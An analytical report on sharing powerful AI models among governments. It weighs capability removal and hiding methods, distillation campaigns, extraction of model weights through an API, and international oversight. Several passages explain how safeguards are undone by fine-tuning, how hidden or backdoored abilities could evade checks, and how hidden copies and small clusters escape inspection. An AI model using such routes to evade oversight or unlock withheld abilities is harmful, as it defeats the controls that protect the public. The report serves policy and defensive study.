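- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text without a label can change any weight.

Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, they also absorb most of what the model learns from dangerous text that nobody labelled. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of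 the amount left unlabelled.

They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then measured how much biology text they had to train it on before it matched a model that had learned the subject normally. For comparison, they tested filtering and RMU, an unlearning method meant to make a finished model forget a subject through further training.

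| Method | Biology text needed to restore the ability |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

To restore the ability after selective gradient masking, a partner would need about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained, which was about 137 million tokens. The method also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured the models' ability to predict biology text, not to help with a dangerous task.

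In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects. They trained a model with 800 million weights and gave it separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The host can keep or delete any combination of the four, so one training run produces 16 possible versions. They report that removal remained about as effective as filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights. However, their retraining test used only about half a million tokens, to represent an attacker with limited resources, and a partner government would have far more resources than that.

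A removable module is also faster to steal than a full model. Each module in the 800-million-weight model has about 49 million weights, or 6% of the total. In a 1-terabyte model, a module of the same proportion would take up about 60 gigabytes. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy the module in six days, compared with 100 for the full model. A partner that already had the reduced copy would then have the full model. The host therefore has to protect the module as carefully as the full model.

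#### Adding removable weights to a finished model

A project may have already trained a model when it decides to share it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move dangerous knowledge into removable weights in three existing models, including Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion weights. All three are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

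Jin and colleagues found the eight experts in each layer that dangerous text used most, relative to ordinary text. They added copies of these experts and weakened the originals. They then trained the copies on dangerous text and the original experts on ordinary text, and taught the router to send each kind to the right place. Finally, they deleted the copies and used RMU to suppress the dangerous knowledge that was left. The models' scores on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing gives 25%, changed as follows:

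| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Added experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Added experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Host fine-tunes the full model, then deletes the added experts | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Someone fine-tunes the reduced copy | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, where the host finishes all its fine-tuning before it deletes the experts. A partner with a reduced copy is closer to the situation in the last row, where the researchers fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed. The partner could therefore restore much of the ability by accident while adapting the model to office work.

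For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning brought the score back almost exactly to its level before RMU. This suggests that much of the knowledge never moved into the removable experts and that RMU had only suppressed it. The method still did better than RMU alone, where the same fine-tuning raised the scores to between 71.5% and 81.0%. The lowest scores in the table are hard to interpret, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives 46%.

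Removing a capability can also make the model less useful for legitimate work. When Jin and colleagues removed dangerous biology knowledge from a model, 57–75% of the drop on a general knowledge test came from biology and health subjects, which make up only 15% of the test's questions. The loss would therefore affect a partner's health ministry more than agencies that rarely use this knowledge, such as its tax office.

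### Modules that partners train themselves

In the experiments so far, one developer has all the data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by which each data owner can contribute to a model without showing its data to anyone. Each owner takes a copy of a shared model trained on public text, freezes it, and trains an additional expert beside it on private data. All the experts learn to work with the same frozen model, so the project can combine them later without joint training.

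Each owner also supplies a list of numbers describing the kind of text its expert handles, and the router uses these lists to choose between experts. To remove an owner's contribution, the project deletes the expert and its list. Nothing learned from that owner's data remains, because training on that data changed no other weights.

Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets, including news, code and mathematics, in models with up to 37 billion weights. On average across 31 tasks, the combined model scored 41% higher in relative terms than the public model alone, and 10.1% higher than separately trained models merged with earlier methods.

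A joint project could use this design when its members distrust the host. A ministry could train an expert on its own confidential reports, keep the data at home, and decide which other members may use the expert. But Shi and colleagues developed the design to protect data ownership rather than to withhold dangerous abilities. The public model may already have learned dangerous material from the internet, so the project would have to filter that model's training data too. Any partner with the public model can also train a new expert in the same way, so withholding an expert helps only if its training data is hard to obtain.

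A model's experts can also specialise without separate training. *EMO* (2026) describes a model whose experts form groups by subject during training, and suggests switching off the groups for gambling or adult content in products for children. This may be enough for a children's app, but even when one group handles most of a subject, the others may still contain information about it.

### Hiding an ability instead of removing it

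Some methods leave an ability in the weights but limit who can use it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. A password-locked model shows an ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) proposes extra experts that stay hidden from the router unless a request carries valid authorisation. *No More, No Less* (2026) limits the calculations a model can perform for each request, without changing its weights.

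Controls that hide a model's capabilities can work with hosted access, but they are much weaker once the partner has a copy of the model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to unlock an ability that a model had been trained to hide unless given a password. This could work even when the examples covered only part of the subject. Without examples, rewarding the model for better answers often worked too, though less reliably.

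A partner may not even need examples of the hidden ability to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made this safeguard ineffective but did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A capable model may be able to use a dangerous fact it never learned if the user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each given with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the supplied text, but none of the defences worked when the researchers both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model.

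O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if it only finds information that a person could look up. This is persuasive for their test, where the answer was in a single summary, but less so for a stronger model that can combine hundreds of documents and work out the missing steps. A partner's own specialists could do the same, but more slowly.

A host can also use this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connecting it to the model only for trusted users. In a joint project, every partner could use the same filtered model, and those with permission could consult the database on the host's site. If the host later stopped trusting a partner, it could cut off that partner's access to the database, but it couldn't take back what the partner had already read.

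General skill is a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in biology because finding flaws in software depends heavily on general programming ability, which partners will probably want. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of the training text. Jin and colleagues did reduce scores on a cybersecurity test to 26–29% before further fine-tuning, but that test is also multiple-choice, so a low score doesn't show that the model is unable to break into a network.

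### Checking what the partner received

A partner can test how good its copy is, but it can't test how much better the host's version is. If the copy does badly in chemistry, the host may have removed more than it admitted, or the full model may be weak in chemistry too. Asking the host's version the same questions helps only if the host is running the full model.

Partners would have more assurance if they approved the filters together and inspected the training records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists as priorities shared filters for weapons-related text and tests of whether someone can easily retrain a model to recover removed knowledge. Such tests would help partners confirm that the knowledge was really gone, but not that the host had removed only what they agreed on.

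Retraining can also help a partner find out whether the host has removed an ability or only hidden it. The partner can fine-tune its copy on the subject and see how quickly it improves. In the Wikipedia experiment, relearning biology took about a seventh as much text after unlearning as after selective gradient masking. Other members could use the same test before the host sends anyone a reduced copy.

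Fine-tuning can reveal a hidden capability only if the tester knows which subject to try. If the host planted a backdoor, a partner that can't guess what it does won't have useful examples for fine-tuning. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a single set of weights that shows different abilities when rearranged in the right way. A partner could have all of these weights and still not know everything the model can do. The paper presents this as a legitimate form of tiered access and contrasts it with work on distributing models covertly.

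Separate modules make part of the checking easier. A partner that trained a module knows what data went into it and can keep the only copy. The shared base model is still as hard to check as any other model, and every partner's version depends on it.

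## How capability leaks when the weights stay put

A partner can gain some of a model's abilities even if the weights never leave a guarded data centre. It can train its own model on the original's answers, work out details of the original from its responses, or hire someone who knows how the project trained it.

### How answers become training data

Distillation starts with a large set of questions about the skill that the copier wants. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them. The copier throws out the wrong answers, for example by running any computer code to see if it works, and fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the rest. For each token in the teacher's answer, the training software calculates an error:

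error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

The error is 2.3 if the student gave that token a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gave 90%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. If the answers include the teacher's working, the student is trained on the steps as well as the result.

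A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the copier then trains the student to earn higher grades. It can write thousands of exercises for the student to practise on, too. A host that watches only for people collecting long answers could miss the grading, because a grade may be a single number.

Distillation doesn't replace the rest of training. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges yield 16 billion tokens, about 3% of the text O'Brien and colleagues used to train a model with only 6.9 billion weights. Anyone copying a model this way therefore needs a capable model and plenty of computing power before they begin, so distillation helps a partner with its own AI programme much more than one without.

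### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

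| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme and asked it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

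Similar accusations had been made before. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024, and that Google documented attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models.

Anthropic's later counts are much higher. It told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to Lawfare. By September, it was accusing seven China-based laboratories and attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in a period that began in May, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Either the campaign grew quickly after early June or Anthropic later linked more of the same traffic to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation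 case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models.

On 8 September, three American agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

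The Chinese embassy in Washington called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes it as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. These replies don't address Anthropic's figures for individual companies.

#### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic counted exchanges and accounts and linked them to laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same operators. This is fairly strong evidence that someone was collecting Claude's answers in bulk, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

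Anthropic claims that the Chinese models' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its post does not measure how much the models improved as a result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much capability has leaked. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the February total, but a small set of well-chosen reasoning examples could improve a student model more than millions of routine coding requests. A better test would train two copies of the same student, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and compare them. American laboratories can't run this test on DeepSeek's model, but they could run it on their own smaller ones. Independent benchmarks show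 that some Chinese models are close to the frontier, but good research, published methods and experienced staff could produce the same scores.

#### A partner with a legitimate account

The campaigns needed fake accounts because Anthropic had barred the laboratories. A partner in a joint project has permission to use the model, and its ordinary work could produce just as much material. If 50,000 officials each ask ten questions a day and their government keeps the transcripts, it will have 16 million exchanges after 32 working days. The officials' questions would cover more subjects than the government needs to copy the model, but it could add targeted questions without changing the volume much.

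An agreement can forbid the partner to train on the model's answers, but the training would happen on the partner's own computers, where the host can't see it.

### Recovering parts of a model through its interface

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered some of a model's weights using only ordinary paid access (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They targeted the projection layer, the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token.

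"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the whole projection layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This also revealed their hidden dimensions (the number of internal values per token), 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had not confirmed. The paper also found the hidden dimension of the larger GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its projection layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

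The recovered layers had one ambiguity. Many different grids of numbers would produce the same scores if the earlier layers changed to match, so the attack can't identify the original grid. Long and colleagues' changing weights rely on the same property.

A projection layer is a small part of a large model. In a model with a trillion weights, 16,000 internal numbers per token and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it would have 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3% of the total. A thief can't run the model with only those weights, but learns something about its design.

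*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) reports that attacks on large language models had by then recovered isolated components: the last layer, hidden prompts, and the rule a model uses to choose its next token. The paper's own work is on the theory of copying much simpler models. That summary of attacks is two years old, and they may have improved since. A partner that wants the model's abilities would still have little reason to reconstruct its exact weights, because distillation doesn't need them.

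Hosts can make this kind of attack harder by returning less detail about token probabilities, but this also hinders safety testers, who need that detail.

### What people take with them

In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Bill Gates had set up in China in 1998, introduced deep residual networks. The central idea fits on one line:

output = x + F(x)

Here x is the input to a group of layers and F(x) is what those layers calculate from it. The network passes on x + F(x) instead of F(x) alone, which makes networks with many layers much easier to train. Today's language models use the same technique, and anyone who understands it can use it at another employer without taking a file.

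Microsoft's team published the idea, so others could use it without stealing it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites Microsoft Research Asia as an example of research that crosses the divide between the United States and China. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

Staff can also take their employer's secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Klaus Fuchs and A. Q. Khan took secrets from joint nuclear projects.

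A good method can stay valuable for longer than a copied model. A copy loses its advantage as newer models appear, but a method that halves the cost of training also halves it for the next model, so its owner keeps an advantage until competitors discover the method too.

#### Research that partners can share

A joint project can't keep all its methods secret from its own researchers, so it has to decide what they may work on together. Bucknall and colleagues examine this for rival states and safety research. They ask whether working together would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They apply these questions to four areas of research:

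| Area | Main concerns | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about a model or data centre) | Inspectors learn about hardware and its weaknesses; a rival hides a backdoor in the checking tool | Develop the tools in the open and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols (shared safety procedures and standards) | States bend the standards to their own advantage | Stick to what all sides already know |
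| Infrastructure (shared computers and research software) | Rivals use it to build more capable models or tamper with it | Share testing software instead of access to national systems |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Methods that bring out a model's full ability also improve its performance | Work on less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols less difficult to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against sharing the other two. They base their ratings on reasoning rather than measurements, and leave the benefits of cooperation for others to study.

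Evaluations can spread capability even among friendly partners. Testers need techniques that improve a model's performance to find out how dangerous it could be, but anyone who learns these techniques can use them to get more out of other models. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. If the host keeps its best techniques to itself, its partners may underestimate what the model can do.

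The safest things to share are often those that help everyone protect what they already have. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could similarly agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own defences secret.

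### What the defences cost an honest partner

Anthropic says it has built software to detect distillation, shares information with other companies, and has made its account checks stricter. Its post doesn't give figures for how much these measures reduce distillation or inconvenience customers. Partners in a joint project would therefore have to estimate the burden from how they would use the model.

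Rate limits restrict the number of questions. Lawfare's figures for the Alibaba campaign work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day. A lower limit would have slowed the campaign, but a programmer can easily use 26 exchanges in a morning. A limit on the partner's total would be harder to get around with extra accounts. To spread 16 million exchanges over a working year of 250 days, the host would have to allow only 64,000 a day. The government with 50,000 officials would then get little more than one question per official a day.

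Many hosts hide the model's written reasoning and return only the answer or a summary. This deprives a copier of the richest training material, but it also prevents a health ministry from checking how the model reached a recommendation. Copiers may also be able to get around it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out reasoning for finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. These methods might not recover the original reasoning, but a plausible version may be good enough to train on. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop a copier from using the hosted model to grade another model's answers.

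Identity checks work best against strangers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most, so honest students and small companies now face more checks. In a joint project, the host already knows the partner. Requiring a named account for every official would help the host notice if someone resold access, but an intelligence agency would probably refuse because the host could also see which official was asking about which subject.

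A host can also alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training another model. Anthropic is developing such safeguards and wants to avoid making the service worse for legitimate customers. That may be difficult, because honest users and people copying the model both want correct, clear answers. Small changes in wording might do little harm to a translation, but errors that spoil a student model's training could also mislead an official who reads them. If the host altered answers secretly, a partner testing the model's safety would be measuring the alterations as well as the model. The partner would also be unable to tell a defence against distillation from deliberate sabotage.

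A project can guard against leaks through people by separating its teams so that few people know the whole training method. One team might prepare data while another designs the model. The data team would then find it harder to learn which data helped, and safety researchers might miss problems that arise from combining the data and the design. The partner's scientists would also go home knowing only part of the method. A government that joined because it feared falling permanently behind would then have much less reason to take part.

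### What a delay is worth

These drawbacks are harder to accept because developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, often match a restricted capability within months rather than years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined many benchmarks into one index and compared the best open and closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the open models were four months behind.

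Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months is rather generous to the open models. It counts an open model as having caught up if its score is plausibly as good as the closed model's, given the uncertainty in both. If the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

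For particular abilities, the lag varies. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, on short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises two further comparisons:

| Source | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
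| AISI | Longer simulated cyberattacks | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Working out furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |

AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber abilities, so by its tests open models are catching up.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers focus more on the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, adds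 that standard tests run models in a simple setup instead of the software that developers train them to use, so the scores may not reflect how well the models work in practice.

#### When the average misleads

A lag of four months means that today's best open model matches the closed models of four months ago. Open models may take more or less time than that to match today's closed models. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 until 1 April, when a new one scores 130. On 1 June, an open model reaches 100, so the lag is two months. If open models then gain 5 points a month, they won't reach 130 until 1 December, eight months after the closed model did.

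Something similar happened in cybersecurity. AISI says two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in ability it has seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later but performed like closed models from November and February. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

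The published averages also come mostly from models that the public can query. Chinese developers might take longer to match a project that gives outsiders no access if Anthropic is right that they owe much of their progress to distillation. The delay would be much smaller if their progress comes mainly from their own research. The evidence on distillation can't settle which explanation is closer to the truth.

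#### How much a withheld copy protects

The value of withholding a copy falls as the model ages. If open models take L months to match a particular ability, and the project gives a partner a copy of the model when it is a months old, the copy puts the partner ahead of the public for about

L − a months

If open models lag by four months, a copy of a new model gives the partner a four-month lead over them, and a copy of a four-month-old model gives it none. If the lag for cyberattacks is seven months, the older copy still gives the partner a three-month lead in that area. A project that wants to share older weights should therefore compare them with the best open model on each dangerous ability, instead of choosing an age based on the average lag.

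The value of those months depends on how people use them. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good one, but the fixes protect users only once they reach them. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A head start of several months does little for an organisation that takes a year to update its software.

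Protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer than patching software. A few months might be enough to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine. A short delay therefore gives less protection in biology than in cybersecurity, unless the project also keeps the dangerous knowledge out of the models it shares and open developers do the same.

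## Who oversees access, and what they can detect

A joint project needs an overseer that can see who has access to the weights and notice when someone breaks the rules. A lead of a few months over open models is worth little if a partner can pass on its copy in the first week without anyone finding out. The overseer could be the project's own board, the host state's security agency, an independent evaluator inside the laboratory, or an international agency. These differ most in whom they answer to and whether they can revoke access.

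| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it may see | Power over access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project board | The member governments | Access records and whatever the staff report | Can refuse or withdraw access, if the host's staff obey it |
| Host state's security agency | The host government | Sites, staff and networks, including the partners' traffic | Can cut off a partner in practice, whatever the agreement says |
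| Evaluator inside the laboratory | So far, the laboratory it examines | What its contract allows | None, but it can publish its findings |
| International agency | The states that sign its treaty | What the treaty allows, mostly at declared sites | Reports breaches, and the member states decide what to do |

### Whom each overseer answers to

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a project that the US government runs alone. Congress would give the board binding authority over decisions such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind the models grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The people who estimate the risks would work separately from those who manage them.

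A joint project could also require the board to approve every new copy of the weights. But the project's members would have to appoint the board's experts themselves, because a board that got its authority from Congress would give Japan or Germany little protection against the US government.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants urgent warnings to reach the leadership quickly. She cites CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence reports. In its first year, it cut the time these reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An hour is fast enough to pause a training run but too slow to stop a 13-minute transfer, so the limits on copying have to work automatically.

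The host's security agency is best equipped to catch thieves, since it can vet staff and knows which foreign hackers are active. Belfield expects American agencies to run the security of an allied project. However, an agency that answers to the host government is unlikely to stop that government from seizing the project. It could also accuse a partner of leaking and keep the evidence secret. Belfield notes that secrecy helped cause Cold War panics such as the "bomber gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in bombers.

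Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would answer to many governments. It would set standards, inspect computing sites and promote access to AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear energy. Its main leverage would come from a linked agreement whose members would refuse to export the most advanced chips to countries that failed its checks. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. The agency would also take time to build up. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

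### One supervised transfer

Belfield doesn't explain in detail how the international agency would supervise the transfer of weights to a licensed entity. Suppose the project sends a one-terabyte model to a Canadian public agency that has 1,000 processors in 125 servers.

At the licence stage, the overseer examines the Canadian agency's ownership, security and plans before anything leaves the host's site. This review should catch weak security or a hidden foreign owner, but it can't catch a later change in the agency's plans for the model, for example after an election brings in a new government.

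**Shipment.** The project encrypts the weights, and its key service releases the key once attestation shows which software the Canadian machine is running. A thief who intercepts the encrypted file can't use it, and a matching hash shows that nobody swapped or damaged the file on the way. These measures don't cover what happens after the machine decrypts the weights.

**Register of copies.** The overseer records where each copy is and who is responsible for it. Belfield proposes a similar register for chips, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last recorded holder of a missing chip would have to account for it. Copying weights, unlike taking a chip, leaves no gap in the records, because the original stays where it was. A register of copies would still help the overseer catch careless backups, and any unregistered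 copy that an inspector found would be a breach, whatever its holder had used it for.

**Approval of fine-tuning.** The Canadian agency submits its training examples, and the overseer tests the altered model before anyone uses it. This catches mistakes, such as when training on tax records accidentally weakens the model's refusals. It misses any fine-tuning that the agency doesn't declare, and even a small amount can do damage. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised a model's safeguards.

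**Usage logs.** The overseer can compare the work that the site reports with the work its processors could have done:

unexplained processor-hours = processor-hours available − processor-hours reported, including idle time

The site's 1,000 processors provide 720,000 processor-hours in a 30-day month. O'Brien and colleagues used 34 processor-hours to retrain a model with 6.9 billion weights on dangerous biology. If the work grows in proportion to the number of weights, retraining a trillion-weight model in the same way would take about 4,900 processor-hours, or 0.7% of the month's total. Comparing logs with electricity meters would reveal this only if the two normally matched to within less than 0.7%. The comparison would more easily expose a site that secretly trained a large model of its own.

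**Inspection.** Inspectors visit the site, check the registered copy and open some servers chosen at random. Belfield suggests limiting inspections to such sampling, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. If the Canadian agency had altered six of its 125 servers, inspectors who opened 45 would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. A single server with eight recent processors has enough memory to run the model, and if the agency had altered only one server, the chance of finding it would be 36%.

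If Canada breaks the terms, the key service stops responding, inspectors watch the agency erase its registered copy, and the project stops selling Canada chips. Belfield expects the loss of new chips to hurt, because old ones fall behind within years or even months. None of these steps would remove a hidden copy, which the Canadian agency could still run on the processors it already had.

Most of these checks work well against accidents, theft in transit and large-scale cheating by an agency, but poorly against an agency that secretly makes a single copy and uses it sparingly.

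### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The IAEA's traditional detection goals set an amount of nuclear material and a deadline. The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly what a country would need to make one bomb, including losses during production. The deadline is based on how long the country would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
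|---|---|---|
| Fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

The IAEA allows 30 days to detect the diversion of its most urgent category of nuclear material. That deadline makes sense only because the material must still be made into a bomb, which gives other governments time to react. Model weights can be used as soon as they are copied, and a partner could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

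The basic method of nuclear accounting also can't detect copying. Inspectors add up what a plant received, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what is there, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Nuclear inspectors can wipe surfaces to find uranium particles long after someone has moved the uranium, whereas the only trace of copying may be a log that the site itself controls.

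Nuclear accounting also has gaps. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% can't account for about 80 kilograms, enough for ten significant quantities. Inspectors compensate with cameras, seals and unannounced visits. A joint AI project could use the same methods in the rooms where it stores the weights, so the nuclear comparison is more useful for planning how to guard a site than as assurance that a loss would be noticed.

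Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible by arguing that, although a trained model is just software, training one requires huge amounts of equipment and electricity, which inspectors can monitor much as they monitor enrichment plants. The supply chain is even more concentrated than its nuclear equivalent. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument for supervising future training runs, but it does little to help an inspector find copies of a model that has already been trained.

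### Hidden copies and visible computers

An inspector can confirm that a registered copy is where it should be by sending the site a new random number and asking for a hash of that number combined with the weights. Only someone who can read the whole file can answer correctly, and the new number prevents the site from reusing an old answer. She can also prove that a particular disk no longer holds the weights. For a 20-terabyte disk, she writes 20 terabytes of random data to it and reads it all back, which takes a few hours each way over a fast link. If all the data matches, the disk has no room left for the weights.

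These tests work only on disks the inspector can reach. To prove that no other copy exists, she would have to examine every disk that could hold one, including portable drives and computers in other countries. A search that finds nothing makes a hidden copy less likely, but a government could keep a copy at a secret site and still pass every inspection of its declared sites.

Large collections of processors are harder to hide than a disk holding model weights, so an overseer could watch the processors instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the strictest version of this approach. The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI. It would put the United States and China in charge of the agreement. Members would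 ban any cluster of more than 16 H100 processors, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. They would look for undeclared clusters through chip sales, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until secure monitoring hardware became available.

The plan monitors groups of more than 16 H100s, which would make it hard for a partner with a hidden copy of the model to offer it to a whole civil service or train a successor from it. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold a one-terabyte model. An unmonitored group of that size could run the model fast enough for a small team of hackers, though not for a whole country.

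Fine-tuning could also escape notice. The plan requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations, and bans those above 10²⁴. A common estimate puts training at six operations per weight for each token. Training a trillion-weight model on the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would therefore take

6 × 10¹² × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

which is less than a fifth of the lower limit. Scher and colleagues set their limits to catch the development of more capable models, and they believe the plan would be technically sufficient for that purpose today, though they see no political will for it. A joint project that wanted to catch misuse of an existing model would need much lower limits, and would have to inspect far more computers.

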